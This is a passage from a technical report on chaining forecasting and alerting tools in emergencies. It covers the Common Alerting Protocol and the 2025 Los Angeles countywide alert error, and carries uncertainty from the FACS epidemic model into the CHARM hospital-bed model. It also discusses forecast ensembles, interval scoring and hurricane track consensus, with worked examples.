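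Agencies already use other medical vocabularies, and Gangemi and colleagues don't expect them to stop. Matching programs propose which entries mean the same thing, such as the entries for hepatitis B in the new ontology and in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Experts then accept or reject each match, because a wrong match could lead to a wrong decision in a crisis. Another program checks the accepted matches for contradictions. The developers also wrote questions with known answers to test the ontology. For example, one question is whether there can be a disaster without a risk, and the correct answer is no.

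There is still little evidence that this works in practice. Gangemi and colleagues demonstrate it by turning a news report about four meningococcal infections in Chicago into structured data. They give no error rate, and the demonstration doesn't pass a prediction from one tool to another. The concepts they describe mostly concern hazards, events and responses, so the FACS and CHARM teams would probably still have to define "daily admissions" themselves.

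A page of definitions may be enough for two tools. A formal ontology becomes more worthwhile when dozens of agencies join, since they can't all ask each other what a term means. But neither can detect a wrong label. If the FACS team attaches the code for admissions to a column of infections, every program will treat the infections as admissions.

### The Common Alerting Protocol

Public warnings already have a widely used format. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), from the data-standards organisation OASIS, defines a single message that can activate sirens, phones, broadcasts and road signs, each of which converts it into its own form. Software can also send these messages. In one of the standard's example scenarios, sensors along a beach send each other alerts in this format, and a siren sounds when their combined readings indicate a tsunami.

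Every message must have an identifier, a sender, a time, a status, a type and an intended audience. The status shows whether the message is real, part of an exercise or a technical test, which would keep simulated patients out of a real bed plan. The type distinguishes new alerts from updates, cancellations, acknowledgements and rejections. An update or cancellation can identify the earlier message by its sender, identifier and time, so a downstream tool can determine exactly what to withdraw.

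The format is less suitable for predictions:

| What a prediction needs | Where it goes in the protocol | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|
| Time issued | Time sent | Yes |
| Time predicted | Expected start of the event | No |
| Place | A description in words, plus a shape or an area code | The whole area section is optional, but if there is one it must have a description |
| Probability | One of five certainty codes | Yes, in any section that describes an event |
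| Expiry time | Expiry time | No |
| Quantity, unit, interval, model version, input data, assumed policy | No field of their own, but a general-purpose field can hold them | No |

The certainty codes are "observed", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "unknown". "Likely" covers everything above about 50%, so a flood with a 55% chance and one with a 99% chance receive the same code, though a commander might evacuate a hospital only at 99%. A developer could put the exact probability in the general-purpose field, but only tools built to read that field would use it. The protocol therefore suits the final warning in a chain of tools better than the forecasts that lead up to it.

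The OASIS standard's optional fields leave many decisions to the developers of the receiving software. When a message has no expiry time, the standard lets each recipient decide how long it remains in effect. One tool could then drop a flood warning after an hour while another displayed it until the next morning. The standard also allows many fields to be empty and makes developers responsible for checking for empty values wherever they could matter.

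Countries can add stricter rules. Public Safety Canada's *Canadian Profile of the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP-CP) Introduction and Rule Set* adds lists of recognised events and locations so that senders and receivers can use the same codes. In the United States, including a map shape in an alert remained optional, and in January 2025 the shape went missing from one alert.

### The Los Angeles evacuation alert

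On 9 January 2025, after two days of destructive wildfires in Los Angeles County, the Kenneth Fire broke out near West Hills. The county prepared an evacuation warning for people near the fire, but at 3:56 p.m. the warning went to phones across the county, which has 10 million people.

A commander had not entered the area by hand on every system. Los Angeles County (2025), in its reply to a congressional inquiry, describes how such a request normally becomes an alert. The later steps below also draw on guidance from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, FEMA's *TIP 39* (2021):

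1. Commanders at the fire decide which zones need a warning, using a standard map in software from a company called Genasys.
2. Staff at the county's emergency operations centre write the message in a second Genasys program and select the zones.
3. The program sends the message to IPAWS, the federal system that distributes alerts from local authorities.
4. Wireless carriers receive the alert and activate the phone towers in the target area.

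The area disappeared at the third step. According to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025), Los Angeles County staff had set the correct area, but the Genasys software did not upload it to the IPAWS channel for wireless alerts or warn them that it was missing. The county was not aware of anything unusual on the screen while staff were preparing the message, and discovered the mistake only when the public received the message.

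The carriers then followed the rules. Every IPAWS alert must include a county or state code, but a more precise shape is optional. FEMA explains that if there is no shape, carriers activate towers across the whole county. The alert was therefore valid at every later step. A format check could confirm that it had a county code, but couldn't show that somebody had chosen a much smaller area.

The reason the area disappeared is less certain. Garcia's office blames a software failure. Genasys rejects that description, blames a network disruption, and says the area was correct on all its other channels. The company also told the county that it had traced the problem to one version of its user interface, but it couldn't reproduce the error. Danforth, who spoke for Genasys, admitted uncertainty in the Los Angeles Times' *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company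 Says* (2025): "Is it our software? I don't know".

An independent review for the county might have settled this. The congressional report suggested that the reviewers look further into the company's explanation, but they left out the alert, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. One official said the review covered only two other fires.

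The two explanations are compatible. A network fault could have removed the area, and the software still sent the message without it. Networks often fail in disasters, so software for disasters should be able to detect an incomplete message. The problem can also occur without a network fault. *EBS*, a support page from Everbridge, another alerting company, describes a countywide alert that went out because somebody had marked the intended shape "Exclude". The software ignored the shape when it passed the message to FEMA, and the county code determined the area.

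### The rule that would have stopped the message

A simple rule that holds the outgoing message and notifies the operator if the message lacks the area they selected would have been enough. The check has to examine the message as it leaves. Danforth said the shape vanished after staff had configured the alert, so checking what they had entered would have found nothing wrong.

Genasys has since added a warning that tells users when an alert is about to go countywide. The company also says it now confirms that the geographic data match across its channels before it sends anything, and that these changes took effect within 48 hours. The data check is closer to the rule above because it doesn't depend on a busy operator reading another warning.

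IPAWS could not have applied this rule, because a message without a shape looks the same whether the sender wants to reach the whole county or the software has dropped the shape. OnSolve, another alerting company, tells its customers that a message without a county code will be rejected, while a shape is optional. With a small change to the format, each message could specify its intended reach as either "whole county" or "the shape below", and IPAWS could reject any message marked "the shape below" that didn't contain one. Likewise, a bed forecast for a whole region should name the region, and an empty field should never mean "everywhere".

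Holding an evacuation warning is also dangerous, because people near the fire need it quickly. Genasys says that its software cut the average time between an evacuation request and the alert from 40–60 minutes in earlier fires to 6 minutes. The figure is the company's own, but even a much smaller gain would be worth protecting. The software could try for a few seconds to restore the area, then ask the operator whether to select it again or warn the whole county, which may well be better than no warning in a fast fire.

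More specific wording in the alert could also have limited the damage. FEMA advises senders to always state the intended area, because phone signals reach beyond it. The congressional report found the wording vague and lacking in geographic detail. If the message had named the neighbourhoods at risk, people 40 miles away could have seen that it wasn't meant for them. For the same reason, a forecast should include its region's name as well as a code, so that a person who opens the message can notice a mismatch.

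The county cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later, but over the following days some phones received old alerts again, including some from other authorities. The county first said that phone equipment had stored messages during power cuts and sent them when the power returned. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia later ruled out downed towers and blamed overloaded networks, messages without unique identifiers and alerts that stayed active for too long.

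Unique identifiers would let a phone detect repeated alerts, and an earlier expiry time would let it discard old ones. But anyone who switched on their phone after that time would receive no alert, even if the fire was still approaching, so the county would have to keep renewing the alert until the danger passed.

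## Carrying uncertainty from one tool to the next

CHARM reads COVID-19 arrivals from a file that contains a single number for each day, so it can't use an interval even if the forecast message includes one. The bed forecast that reaches the health director may therefore look far more certain than it is.

### From infections to arrivals

FACS is an *agent-based model*, meaning it simulates people individually. It takes the positions of schools, shops, hospitals and housing areas from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and assigns each house one building of each type. It picks the building with the lowest ratio of distance to the square root of size (Saha, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of geography on the importance of parameters in infectious disease models*). A supermarket four times as large as another can therefore attract households from twice as far away.

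Each simulated day, people go to school, work or the shops, depending on their age, unless illness or restrictions keep them at home. In Anagnostou and colleagues' formula, a person who spends twice as long in a building is twice as likely to catch the virus there, and doubling the floor area halves the risk. Some infected people become severely ill and go to hospital. Who infects whom is random, so two runs with identical settings produce different curves.

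The only result CHARM receives from FACS is the number of COVID-19 patients who need intensive care each day. FACS also records their locations, so CHARM can run four times for a region with three hospitals, once for the whole region and once for each hospital.

### From arrivals to beds

CHARM is a *discrete-event simulation* that follows patients through events such as arriving, moving to a recovery ward and going home. A new patient takes a bed in a ward for her type of case. If no bed is free, CHARM sends her to another hospital and stops following her. A patient in intensive care either dies or moves to a recovery ward at the end of her stay there.

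Anagnostou and colleagues publish these example inputs for intensive care:

| Type of patient | Arrivals per day | Days in intensive care | Chance of dying there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0 to 5, most likely 1 | 1 to 9, most likely 6 | 7% |
| Planned surgery | 0 to 4, most likely 1 | 3 to 6, most likely 4 | 2% |
| COVID-19 | "Fixed (read from file)" | 1 to 80, most likely 21 | 39% |

Each range is a *triangular distribution*. The probability rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest.

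CHARM runs many times and draws new lengths of stay, emergencies and surgical patients for each run, but the COVID-19 arrivals stay the same. It then reports averages with 95% confidence intervals. Those intervals leave out uncertainty about how many COVID-19 patients will come, which may well be the largest uncertainty. If they describe the average of the runs, as such intervals usually do, four times as many runs would halve their width without making next month's bed numbers any more certain. A director could easily mistake the narrow band on her graph for a prediction interval.

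CHARM converts emergency and surgical wards to COVID-19 wards when the average occupancy of COVID-19 beds over seven days rises above an upper threshold, and converts them back when it falls below a lower one. Users set both thresholds as percentages. The seven-day average allows for the time staff need to set up a ward. In a published example run, CHARM converted surgical beds on day 3 and converted them back on day 15.

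### What the developers tested

Anagnostou and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper to present the method, leaving case studies and experimental results to later publications. They plotted FACS's output for the London borough of Brent alongside actual data, and showed CHARM's output for one set of inputs. Python Health Data Science's *Reproducing Anagnostou et al. 2022*, part of a project that reproduced the CHARM results, notes that the paper doesn't compare those results with data from a real hospital. It also notes that the paper doesn't examine how the results change with different inputs, which it considers reasonable given the paper's purpose.

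The developers were then preparing case studies in Turkey, Romania and Lithuania. Saha and colleagues later ran FACS for Călărași in Romania, Klaipėda in Lithuania and the London borough of Harrow, which health authorities had selected for STAMINA. But they wanted to learn which properties of a disease matter most in different places, not to predict real epidemics, and they did not use CHARM. Neither publication therefore shows how accurate the two models are when used together.

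### Two patients a day

A simple calculation shows how much the missing interval could matter. Suppose FACS predicts that 2 COVID-19 patients a day will need intensive care (all the forecasts and bed capacities in these examples are invented). The average of a triangular distribution is the sum of its three values divided by three, so the average stay is

(1 + 21 + 80) / 3 = 34 days

If patients keep arriving at the same rate and there are always enough beds, the average number of occupied beds is the number of arrivals per day times the average stay in days, or 2 × 34 = 68. Using the most likely stay of 21 days instead would give 42 beds, 26 too few, because a minority of very long stays pulls the average up.

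The actual number will vary around 68. How widely it varies depends on what the calculation treats as uncertain:

| What is uncertain | 95% range for occupied beds |
|---|---|
| Lengths of stay, with exactly 2 arrivals every day | 59 to 77 |
| Lengths of stay and the day-to-day number of arrivals, which averages exactly 2 | 52 to 84 |
| Both of these and the average itself, with a 95% interval of 1 to 4 a day | 32 to 140 |

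The first row is what CHARM would produce from a file with a 2 on every line. The second row assumes that patients arrive independently of each other, so that daily arrivals follow a *Poisson distribution*. The number of occupied beds then also follows a Poisson distribution, with a standard deviation of √68, or about 8.2, so the range is 68 ± 1.96 × 8.2.

In the third row, the average need alone ranges from 1 × 34 = 34 beds to 4 × 34 = 136, and day-to-day chance widens this range a little. The calculation assumes that the true average is as likely to be below 2 as above it, and that halving and doubling are equally likely. A region with 90 beds looks almost certainly safe in the first two rows but has about a one-in-five chance of running out in the third.

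These figures describe a *steady state*, which real epidemics seldom reach. Some patients stay for 80 days, so arrivals would have to remain constant for 80 days before an empty ward reached its long-run average. After three weeks of 2 arrivals a day, the ward would have only about 39 patients.

The steady state also exaggerates the uncertainty for the health director, who wants a forecast for three weeks from now. Suppose 68 patients are in intensive care today after a long period of 2 arrivals a day. On average, 29.4 of them will still be there in three weeks, regardless of new infections. New patients will occupy another 19.3 beds if 1 arrives each day, or 77.2 if 4 do. The average need therefore runs from 48.7 to 106.6 beds. This is narrower than the steady-state range of 34 to 136, but she still can't tell from it whether 90 beds will be enough.

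The assumed length of stay may also be wrong. Wikman-Jorgensen, Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Hospitalization Forecast to Inform COVID-19 Pandemic Planning and Resource Allocation*, fitted a curve to the stays of intensive-care patients at a hospital in Alicante, Spain. The average stay on that curve is about 19 days, so 2 arrivals a day would need 38 beds instead of 68. A region that used CHARM's example stays without checking them against its own patients' stays could make a larger error than a poor forecast of arrivals would.

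### How a threshold magnifies a small error

Suppose the region has 80 COVID-19 beds and an upper threshold of 90%, so CHARM converts a surgical ward when the average number of patients exceeds 72. If FACS predicts 2.0 arrivals a day, the region needs 68 beds on average and the surgical ward stays open. If FACS predicts 2.2, which is only 1.4 more patients a week, the region needs about 75 beds and CHARM converts the ward.

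In CHARM's example inputs, an average of 1.7 surgical patients a day need intensive care. If the ward remains converted for two weeks, about 23 of them lose their beds, and the hospitals have to postpone the operations or find room elsewhere. The same 10% error would be harmless in a quiet month, when it might change the need from 34 beds to 37. An upstream tool's average error is therefore a poor guide to the damage it could do downstream unless the designer also knows how close the region usually is to a threshold.

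The two forecasts differ less than the conversion decision suggests. Because of day-to-day chance alone, more than 72 patients will need a bed on about 29% of days if the average is 68, and on about 60% of days if the average is 75. A director who sees these percentages can weigh the risk of a shortage against 23 postponed operations. If she sees only "ward open" or "ward converted", she can't tell that the decision was close in either case.

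### Running the downstream tool many times

The region can keep the uncertainty by giving CHARM many possible files of arrivals instead of one. *VECMAtk* (2020) describes software that already runs FACS repeatedly to account for chance, so a link could pass on the separate runs:

1. Run FACS 500 times, varying the infection rate and other uncertain settings as well as the chance events.
2. Save the daily arrivals from each run in a separate file.
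3. Run CHARM on every file, drawing new lengths of stay each time.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, and the share of runs in which the beds run out or a ward is converted.

The settings have to vary in the first step because 500 runs with the same infection rate show only the effect of chance. If that rate is too low, most of the runs will predict too few patients.

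Averaging the FACS runs before passing the result to CHARM would again hide the risk of a bed shortage, although it would save time. Suppose there is a 25% chance of 1 arrival a day, a 50% chance of 2 and a 25% chance of 4. The average is 2.25, which needs 76.5 beds in the steady state, so a region with 90 beds appears to have enough. But 4 arrivals a day would need 136 beds, so the region has a 25% chance of being 46 beds short.

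Computing time limits how many runs are practical. Saha and colleagues report that simulating about 200,000 people for 400 days takes around an hour on a single processor core and less than a minute on 128 cores of a supercomputer. At that rate, 500 runs would take about three weeks on one core or about eight hours on the supercomputer. A shorter forecast or fewer runs would take less time, but with only 50 runs, each end of a 95% range depends on one or two of them.

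Sampling is unsuitable when the possible futures depend on a decision that somebody still has to make. If the decision is whether to close schools, CHARM should run separately on the FACS files for each policy, and the director should see both bed forecasts, because their average would describe a policy that nobody is considering.

### Why a daily interval isn't enough

A simpler link might send CHARM an interval for each day and let it draw a random number of arrivals from each. That would make the bed forecast too certain, because forecast errors on neighbouring days tend to go in the same direction. If the infection rate in FACS is too low, it will predict too few patients on both Monday and Tuesday.

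Suppose the average number of patients arriving per day is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1 to 4. If that average stays constant for three weeks, between 21 and 84 patients will arrive, leaving aside day-to-day chance. If CHARM drew a new value from the interval every day, high and low days would largely cancel out, and the total would usually be between 38 and 52. Both calculations use the same daily interval, but the second almost rules out a large wave.

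*A modular approach to forecasting COVID-19 hospital bed occupancy* (Tobin, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain that avoided this problem and ran every week for Australia's national decision-making committees. The hospital model could not use the daily intervals that forecasters commonly publish, so it took complete curves of future cases from a separate forecast that combined several models. Tobin, Walker and colleagues recommend that forecasting groups publish such curves whenever possible.

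Each simulation used one sampled case curve, one sampled set of estimates of patients' ages and risk of needing hospital, and one sampled set of lengths of stay. The program compared the simulated bed counts with a week of actual counts and discarded simulations that didn't match. It continued until it had 1,000 good matches, and accepted looser ones if it couldn't find enough. Running the simulations for all eight states and territories took less than an hour on an eight-core computer, so a region doesn't necessarily need a supercomputer to pass samples between tools. But this hospital model is much quicker than FACS, and the hour doesn't include producing the case forecasts.

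The results for March to September 2022 were mixed. Forecasts tended to be too low before an epidemic peak and too high after it. In New South Wales, ward forecasts kept predicting a decline in late May and early June, and did not show the next wave until late June, almost a month after occupancy had stopped falling. Overall, the chain did better than a simple forecast based on recent bed counts in most places, but at two to three weeks ahead it did worse for wards in New South Wales, Western Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. Some forecasts were overconfident, particularly those for wards in Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory.

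Errors in the case forecast tended to reappear in the ward forecast. Passing 1,000 curves doesn't help if they all miss a new variant. FACS has a similar weakness. *Model Input Verification of Large Scale Simulations* (2024) warns that a wrong entry in the FACS file of public-health measures can prevent a measure from starting or give it the wrong strength. If the file mistakenly omits a school closure, schools will stay open in every run, and the range of results may be narrow but completely wrong.

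### Finding the input that matters most

A range of 32 to 140 beds reflects the uncertainty but is not very helpful. The director would also benefit from knowing why the range is so wide, because someone may be able to narrow it.

A *Sobol index* measures how much of the variation in a result comes from one input. For a result y and an input p, it is

S = V(E(y | p)) / V(y)

V(y) is the variance of the result when all the uncertain inputs vary. E(y | p) is the average result for a given value of p, and its variance measures how much that average changes as p changes. An index of 0 means that varying p on its own leaves the average result unchanged, and an index of 1 means that p accounts for all the variation.

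In the example with 1 to 4 arrivals a day, the variance of occupied beds is about 770, of which about 698 comes from uncertainty about the average number of arrivals. The index is 698 / 770, or 0.91, so the region would gain far more from a better forecast of arrivals than from a more detailed simulation of which patient leaves on which day. But this calculation assumes that the distribution of stays is correct, and any input held fixed has an index of zero, however wrong it may be.

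Saha and colleagues calculated Sobol indices for four properties of the disease in FACS, using 256 runs for each region. The influence of each property varied with the region and the stage of the epidemic. In Călărași, where many households share a small number of central shops, the infection rate was by far the main influence on daily hospital admissions during the second wave. In Harrow, the time that people with mild illness took to recover also mattered a lot in that wave, probably because they could still get worse and need hospital care. Harrow's health authority might therefore learn more from following patients at home than Călărași's would.

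These results are for simulated admissions, with restrictions and vaccination plans held constant. A region that links FACS to CHARM would have to recalculate the indices for occupied beds and include lengths of stay. It could then put a short note beside the bed forecast, such as "most of this range comes from the infection rate".

### When acting on a forecast makes it wrong

Suppose FACS predicts 4 intensive-care patients a day, CHARM calculates they will need 136 beds, and the government then closes schools. Arrivals fall to 2 a day and the region needs only 68 beds. Someone who compares the forecast with the number of beds needed will conclude that the forecast was double what it should have been, although it may have been right about what would have happened with schools open. A fairer check is to rerun FACS with the measures the government took.

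Cancelling surgery, by contrast, frees beds without changing how many people catch the virus, so the forecast of COVID-19 patients should still be roughly right. But doctors may admit fewer patients or discharge them sooner as intensive care fills up. Tobin and colleagues suggest that such changes could have made their forecasts too high near peaks, because their model could account for shorter stays only after they had appeared in the data. CHARM draws the lengths of COVID-19 stays from the same distribution however full the ward is.

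An automatic link can also get stuck in a loop. Suppose a downstream tool recommends closing schools when the forecast exceeds 90 beds and reopening them when it doesn't. With schools open, the forecast is 136 beds, so the tool recommends closing them. The next forecast assumes closed schools and predicts 68 beds, so the tool recommends reopening them, which brings the forecast back to 136.

Separate upper and lower thresholds, like those for CHARM's wards, prevent switching when a forecast moves only slightly. Here they would help only if the lower threshold were below 68. The tool should instead compare reopening schools with keeping them closed each time. Because reopening would still lead to 136 beds, the tool would recommend keeping schools closed.

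FACS and CHARM are linked in one direction only, so a shortage of beds in CHARM has no effect on the epidemic in FACS. *The Benefits of a Hybrid Simulation Hub to Deal with Pandemics* (Lather and Eldabi, 2020) sketched a two-way link in which an epidemic model sends intensive-care arrivals to a hospital model and receives the numbers of deaths and survivors in return. The epidemic model could then use a higher death rate when hospitals are full. At the time, a person had to copy most of the data from one program to the other, and so had a chance to notice an implausible number. An automatic version would need its own checks, because an error in either model could pass to the other and back again.

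Real hospital data can also correct the epidemic forecast. *EpiBeds* describes a model that produced weekly forecasts for the UK's health service. The model used hospital occupancy and deaths to estimate both how fast the epidemic was growing and how many beds it would require. If more beds filled than expected, both estimates could change. Tobin and colleagues acknowledge that their chain can't correct the epidemic forecast this way, because bed counts correct only the hospital model. However, keeping the models separate lets different teams improve them without waiting for each other.

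### The Alicante hospitals

Wikman-Jorgensen and colleagues compared bed forecasts from a chain of models with the beds occupied at two hospitals in Alicante. The upstream model multiplied the number of positive COVID-19 tests in each age group by that group's chance of needing hospital care, which ranged from zero for children under 10 to 18.4% for people over 80. It assumed that patients would enter hospital about a week after their test, so it could predict admissions a week ahead. A downstream simulation assigned 15% of admitted patients to intensive care and calculated bed occupancy from lengths of stay measured at one of the hospitals, San Juan.

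The researchers checked the forecasts from July 2020 to January 2022. The table gives the median size of the error, so half of the errors were larger:

| | San Juan | Vega Baja |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions per week | 6 | 2.42 |
| All hospital beds | 20 of 386 (5%) | 18 of 350 (5.1%) |
| Intensive-care beds | 4 of 16 (25%) | 3 of 14 (21.4%) |

The 5% makes the error look small because it is a share of all the hospital's beds, including those for patients without COVID-19. If San Juan had 60 COVID-19 patients, an error of 20 beds would be a third of that number. San Juan's error was 43 beds or more about a quarter of the time. For Vega Baja, the published range for the middle half of the errors is 19.57 to 38.89 beds, which doesn't include the median of 18, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

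The results don't include a comparison with a simple forecast, such as assuming that next week's occupancy will equal today's. Such a forecast can be hard to beat because COVID-19 patients often stay for weeks, as the Australian results show. The researchers also measured how far the predicted number of beds was from the actual number, not how often the actual number fell within a predicted range. The study therefore shows that a chain of two fairly simple models can give usable bed forecasts, but not that the chain estimates its uncertainty correctly.

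The hospitals used the forecasts throughout this period to adjust beds and staff, and to decide when to stop and restart planned surgery. Their managers considered the forecasts precise enough to be useful. For intensive care, whether they are precise enough depends on how many beds a manager keeps in reserve. If San Juan's forecasts were too low as often as too high, 4 spare beds would have covered the error about three-quarters of the time. Covering it about seven-eighths of the time would have taken 7 spare beds, which is nearly half of the unit.

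## Combining several predictions of the same quantity

The two Alicante hospitals had one set of forecasts to judge, but a health director who receives five forecasts of next week's admissions also has to decide which to believe, and she rarely has good grounds for choosing. Combining them into a single ensemble forecast means she doesn't have to. This usually works well, but it can hide a disagreement between the forecasts that she should know about, and it helps much less when the models make the same mistakes.

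### How a forecast hub works

A *forecast hub* collects predictions of the same quantities from many teams and combines them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a University of Massachusetts laboratory started one for COVID-19 in April 2020. By May 2022 it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. A European hub started in March 2021.

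The teams could use any method, but they had to submit their forecasts as *quantiles*. If a team's 5% quantile for admissions is 24, the team sees a 5% chance of fewer than 24. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes the European format, which had 23 quantiles from 1% to 99%. These give a median and both ends of 11 prediction intervals. Software checked the format every week, and the hub then combined the forecasts separately at each quantile. With three models, the result might look like this (the figures in this section's examples are invented):

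| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 | 38 | 57 |
| Model B | 30 | 45 | 70 |
| Model C | 10 | 41 | 250 |
| Mean of the three | 21 | 41 | 126 |
| Median of the three | 24 | 41 | 70 |

Model C's extreme upper value raises the mean to 126 but hardly affects the median. The European hub used the mean at first and switched to the median in July 2021.

### Scoring a forecast that has intervals

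The hubs score forecasts with the *weighted interval score*, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain. It penalises wide intervals, and it penalises intervals that miss the outcome. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, or 0 if y is inside)

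For a forecast with median m and K intervals, the weighted interval score is

WIS = [½ |y − m| + (α₁/2) IS₁ + … + (αₖ/2) ISₖ] / (K + ½), with k = K

Lower is better. Suppose two forecasts of Monday's admissions have the same median but different intervals:

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 40 | 40 |
| 50% interval | 34 to 48 | 38 to 42 |
| 90% interval | 24 to 60 | 35 to 45 |
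| Score if 52 patients arrive | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| Score if 41 patients arrive | 2.3 | 0.8 |

If 52 patients arrive, forecast A's median is off by 12, which adds 6 to the total. Its 50% interval is 14 wide and misses by 4, so its interval score is 14 + 4 × 4 = 30, which adds 0.25 × 30 = 7.5. Its 90% interval is 36 wide and contains the outcome, so it adds 0.05 × 36 = 1.8. The total is 15.3, and dividing by 2.5 gives a score of 6.1. Forecast B does worse because its intervals are too narrow, but it does better than A if 41 patients arrive.

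The score is measured in patients, and for a forecast without intervals it equals the ordinary error, here 12. Scores tend to be lower in quiet weeks because there are fewer patients, so a fair comparison scores every model on the same weeks. The baseline is often a naive forecast that next week will be like this week.

### How the epidemic ensembles did

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that the US hub's ensemble gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of COVID-19 deaths up to October 2021. A third of the 27 single models they scored did no better than the naive baseline. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* that the European ensemble scored better than 83% of the single models' entries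 for cases and 91% of those for deaths.

The ensembles did better than most single models but were still unreliable when a wave was starting, which is when a director most needs a forecast. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, 95% intervals for cases sometimes contained the actual number less than half the time.

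*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons of the CDC's flu forecasting challenge, ending with 2024/25. The CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, while no type of model was consistently best. A single model may well beat the ensemble in a given season, but nobody knows which one will before the season starts.

The CDC was publishing the ensemble again in February 2026, and its *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists universities and a state health department among the contributors. There is little evidence on how well the ensemble performed that winter. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* covers a different forecast, issued in August 2025. The combined peak of the respiratory diseases fell within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave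 as the experts had expected. In Europe, the RespiCast hub has combined forecasts of flu-like illness for 26 countries since 2023, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026).

### How many models, and which ones?

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, recombined the European hub's model forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, covering five countries over 52 weeks, into ensembles of every possible size. Most of the improvement came as ensembles grew from two to four models, and nearly all ensembles of four or more beat the naive baseline. Larger ensembles also differed less from one another, so the choice of models mattered less.

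Becker and colleagues then tried to improve on the full ensemble by keeping only the models that had scored best over the previous four weeks, with and without extra weight for the better ones. Neither method consistently improved on it. They suggest that models' performance changes too much for recent scores to be a good guide. They recommend collecting around four to six models and taking the unweighted median of their predictions.

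That advice suits a region, which is unlikely to have twenty models. However, the study can't show what happens when models are nearly identical or clearly bad, because the European models were neither. STAMINA's early warning system has four neural networks, which meets the recommended number. But if all four were trained on the same case counts, they may be much more alike than the models in the hub.

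### Hurricane tracks and the new AI models

Hurricane forecasters combined models long before COVID-19. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts where a storm's centre will be over the next five days. Its forecasters look at individual models and two kinds of average. A *simple consensus* gives each model equal weight. A *corrected consensus* weights the models by past performance and tries to remove their usual errors, for example by moving a forecast east if that model's forecasts tend to be too far west.

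Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare them for the 2025 Atlantic season. The table gives average errors in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each):

| | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American global model | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| European global model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| Simple consensus | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 189.7 |
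| Corrected consensus (HCCA) | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| Google DeepMind's AI model | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| NHC's official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |

From one to three days ahead, the simple consensus beat every physics-based model in the comparison, including several not shown in the table. At five days, three of those models beat it, but that result comes from only 59 forecasts.

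Weighting by past performance helped here, although it had not helped in the European epidemic hub. One likely reason is that there was more evidence for setting the weights. The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 alone, while a four-week window gives an epidemic team only a few scores for each model. Even so, over 2023 to 2025 as a whole, the simple consensus was slightly better than HCCA at longer lead times.

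The NHC first used AI models in its daily work in the 2025 season. DeepMind's model, which learned from past weather instead of solving physical equations, was more accurate than both averages up to four days ahead. Its forecast is an average of 50 runs, but they all come from one model, so it lacks the protection against a single method's errors that combining different methods provides. NHC operations chief Dan Brown told AFP that the center added the model to some of its consensus forecasts in 2026 (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*).

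By 6 September 2026, the AI model was again ahead of the official track forecast, by up to 30% at five days. HCCA was the best at predicting wind speed, according to preliminary figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). An equally weighted average can therefore be less accurate than its best model alone, when that model has proved much better than the others over hundreds of forecasts.

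### When the median hides two scenarios

Suppose five models predict 100, 110, 300, 310 and 320 admissions next week. The two lowest predictions would mean a quiet week and the other three a crisis, but a director who sees only the median of 300 will think the models roughly agree.

The ensemble's interval may not reveal the split either. Suppose each model gives a 90% interval of 10% on either side of its prediction. The lower ends are then 90, 99, 270, 279 and 288, with a median of 270, and the upper ends have a median of 330. The ensemble's interval is therefore 270 to 330, which makes 100 admissions seem very unlikely even though one model predicted that number.

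The median can also change sharply when predictions are missing. If the team that predicted 320 misses the deadline, the median of the remaining four is 205, which no model predicted. If the team that predicted 310 also drops out, the median is 110, so the forecast has fallen by almost two-thirds although no model has changed its prediction. According to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, the simple track consensus needs at least two of its six member models, while one of the wind-speed averages requires all four. Requiring every member avoids such jumps but sometimes produces no forecast.

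The hub can also combine the models in a way that keeps both scenarios, by drawing an equal number of samples from each model and pooling them. The pooled 90% interval runs from about 96 to 339, and a graph of the samples has two peaks. The interval reflects the uncertainty but is very wide, and the director needs the graph, or a sentence about the two peaks, to understand that 200 is unlikely. She also shouldn't read the pool as a 40% chance of a quiet week, since the 40% is just the share of models that predict one (two of five), not a measured probability.

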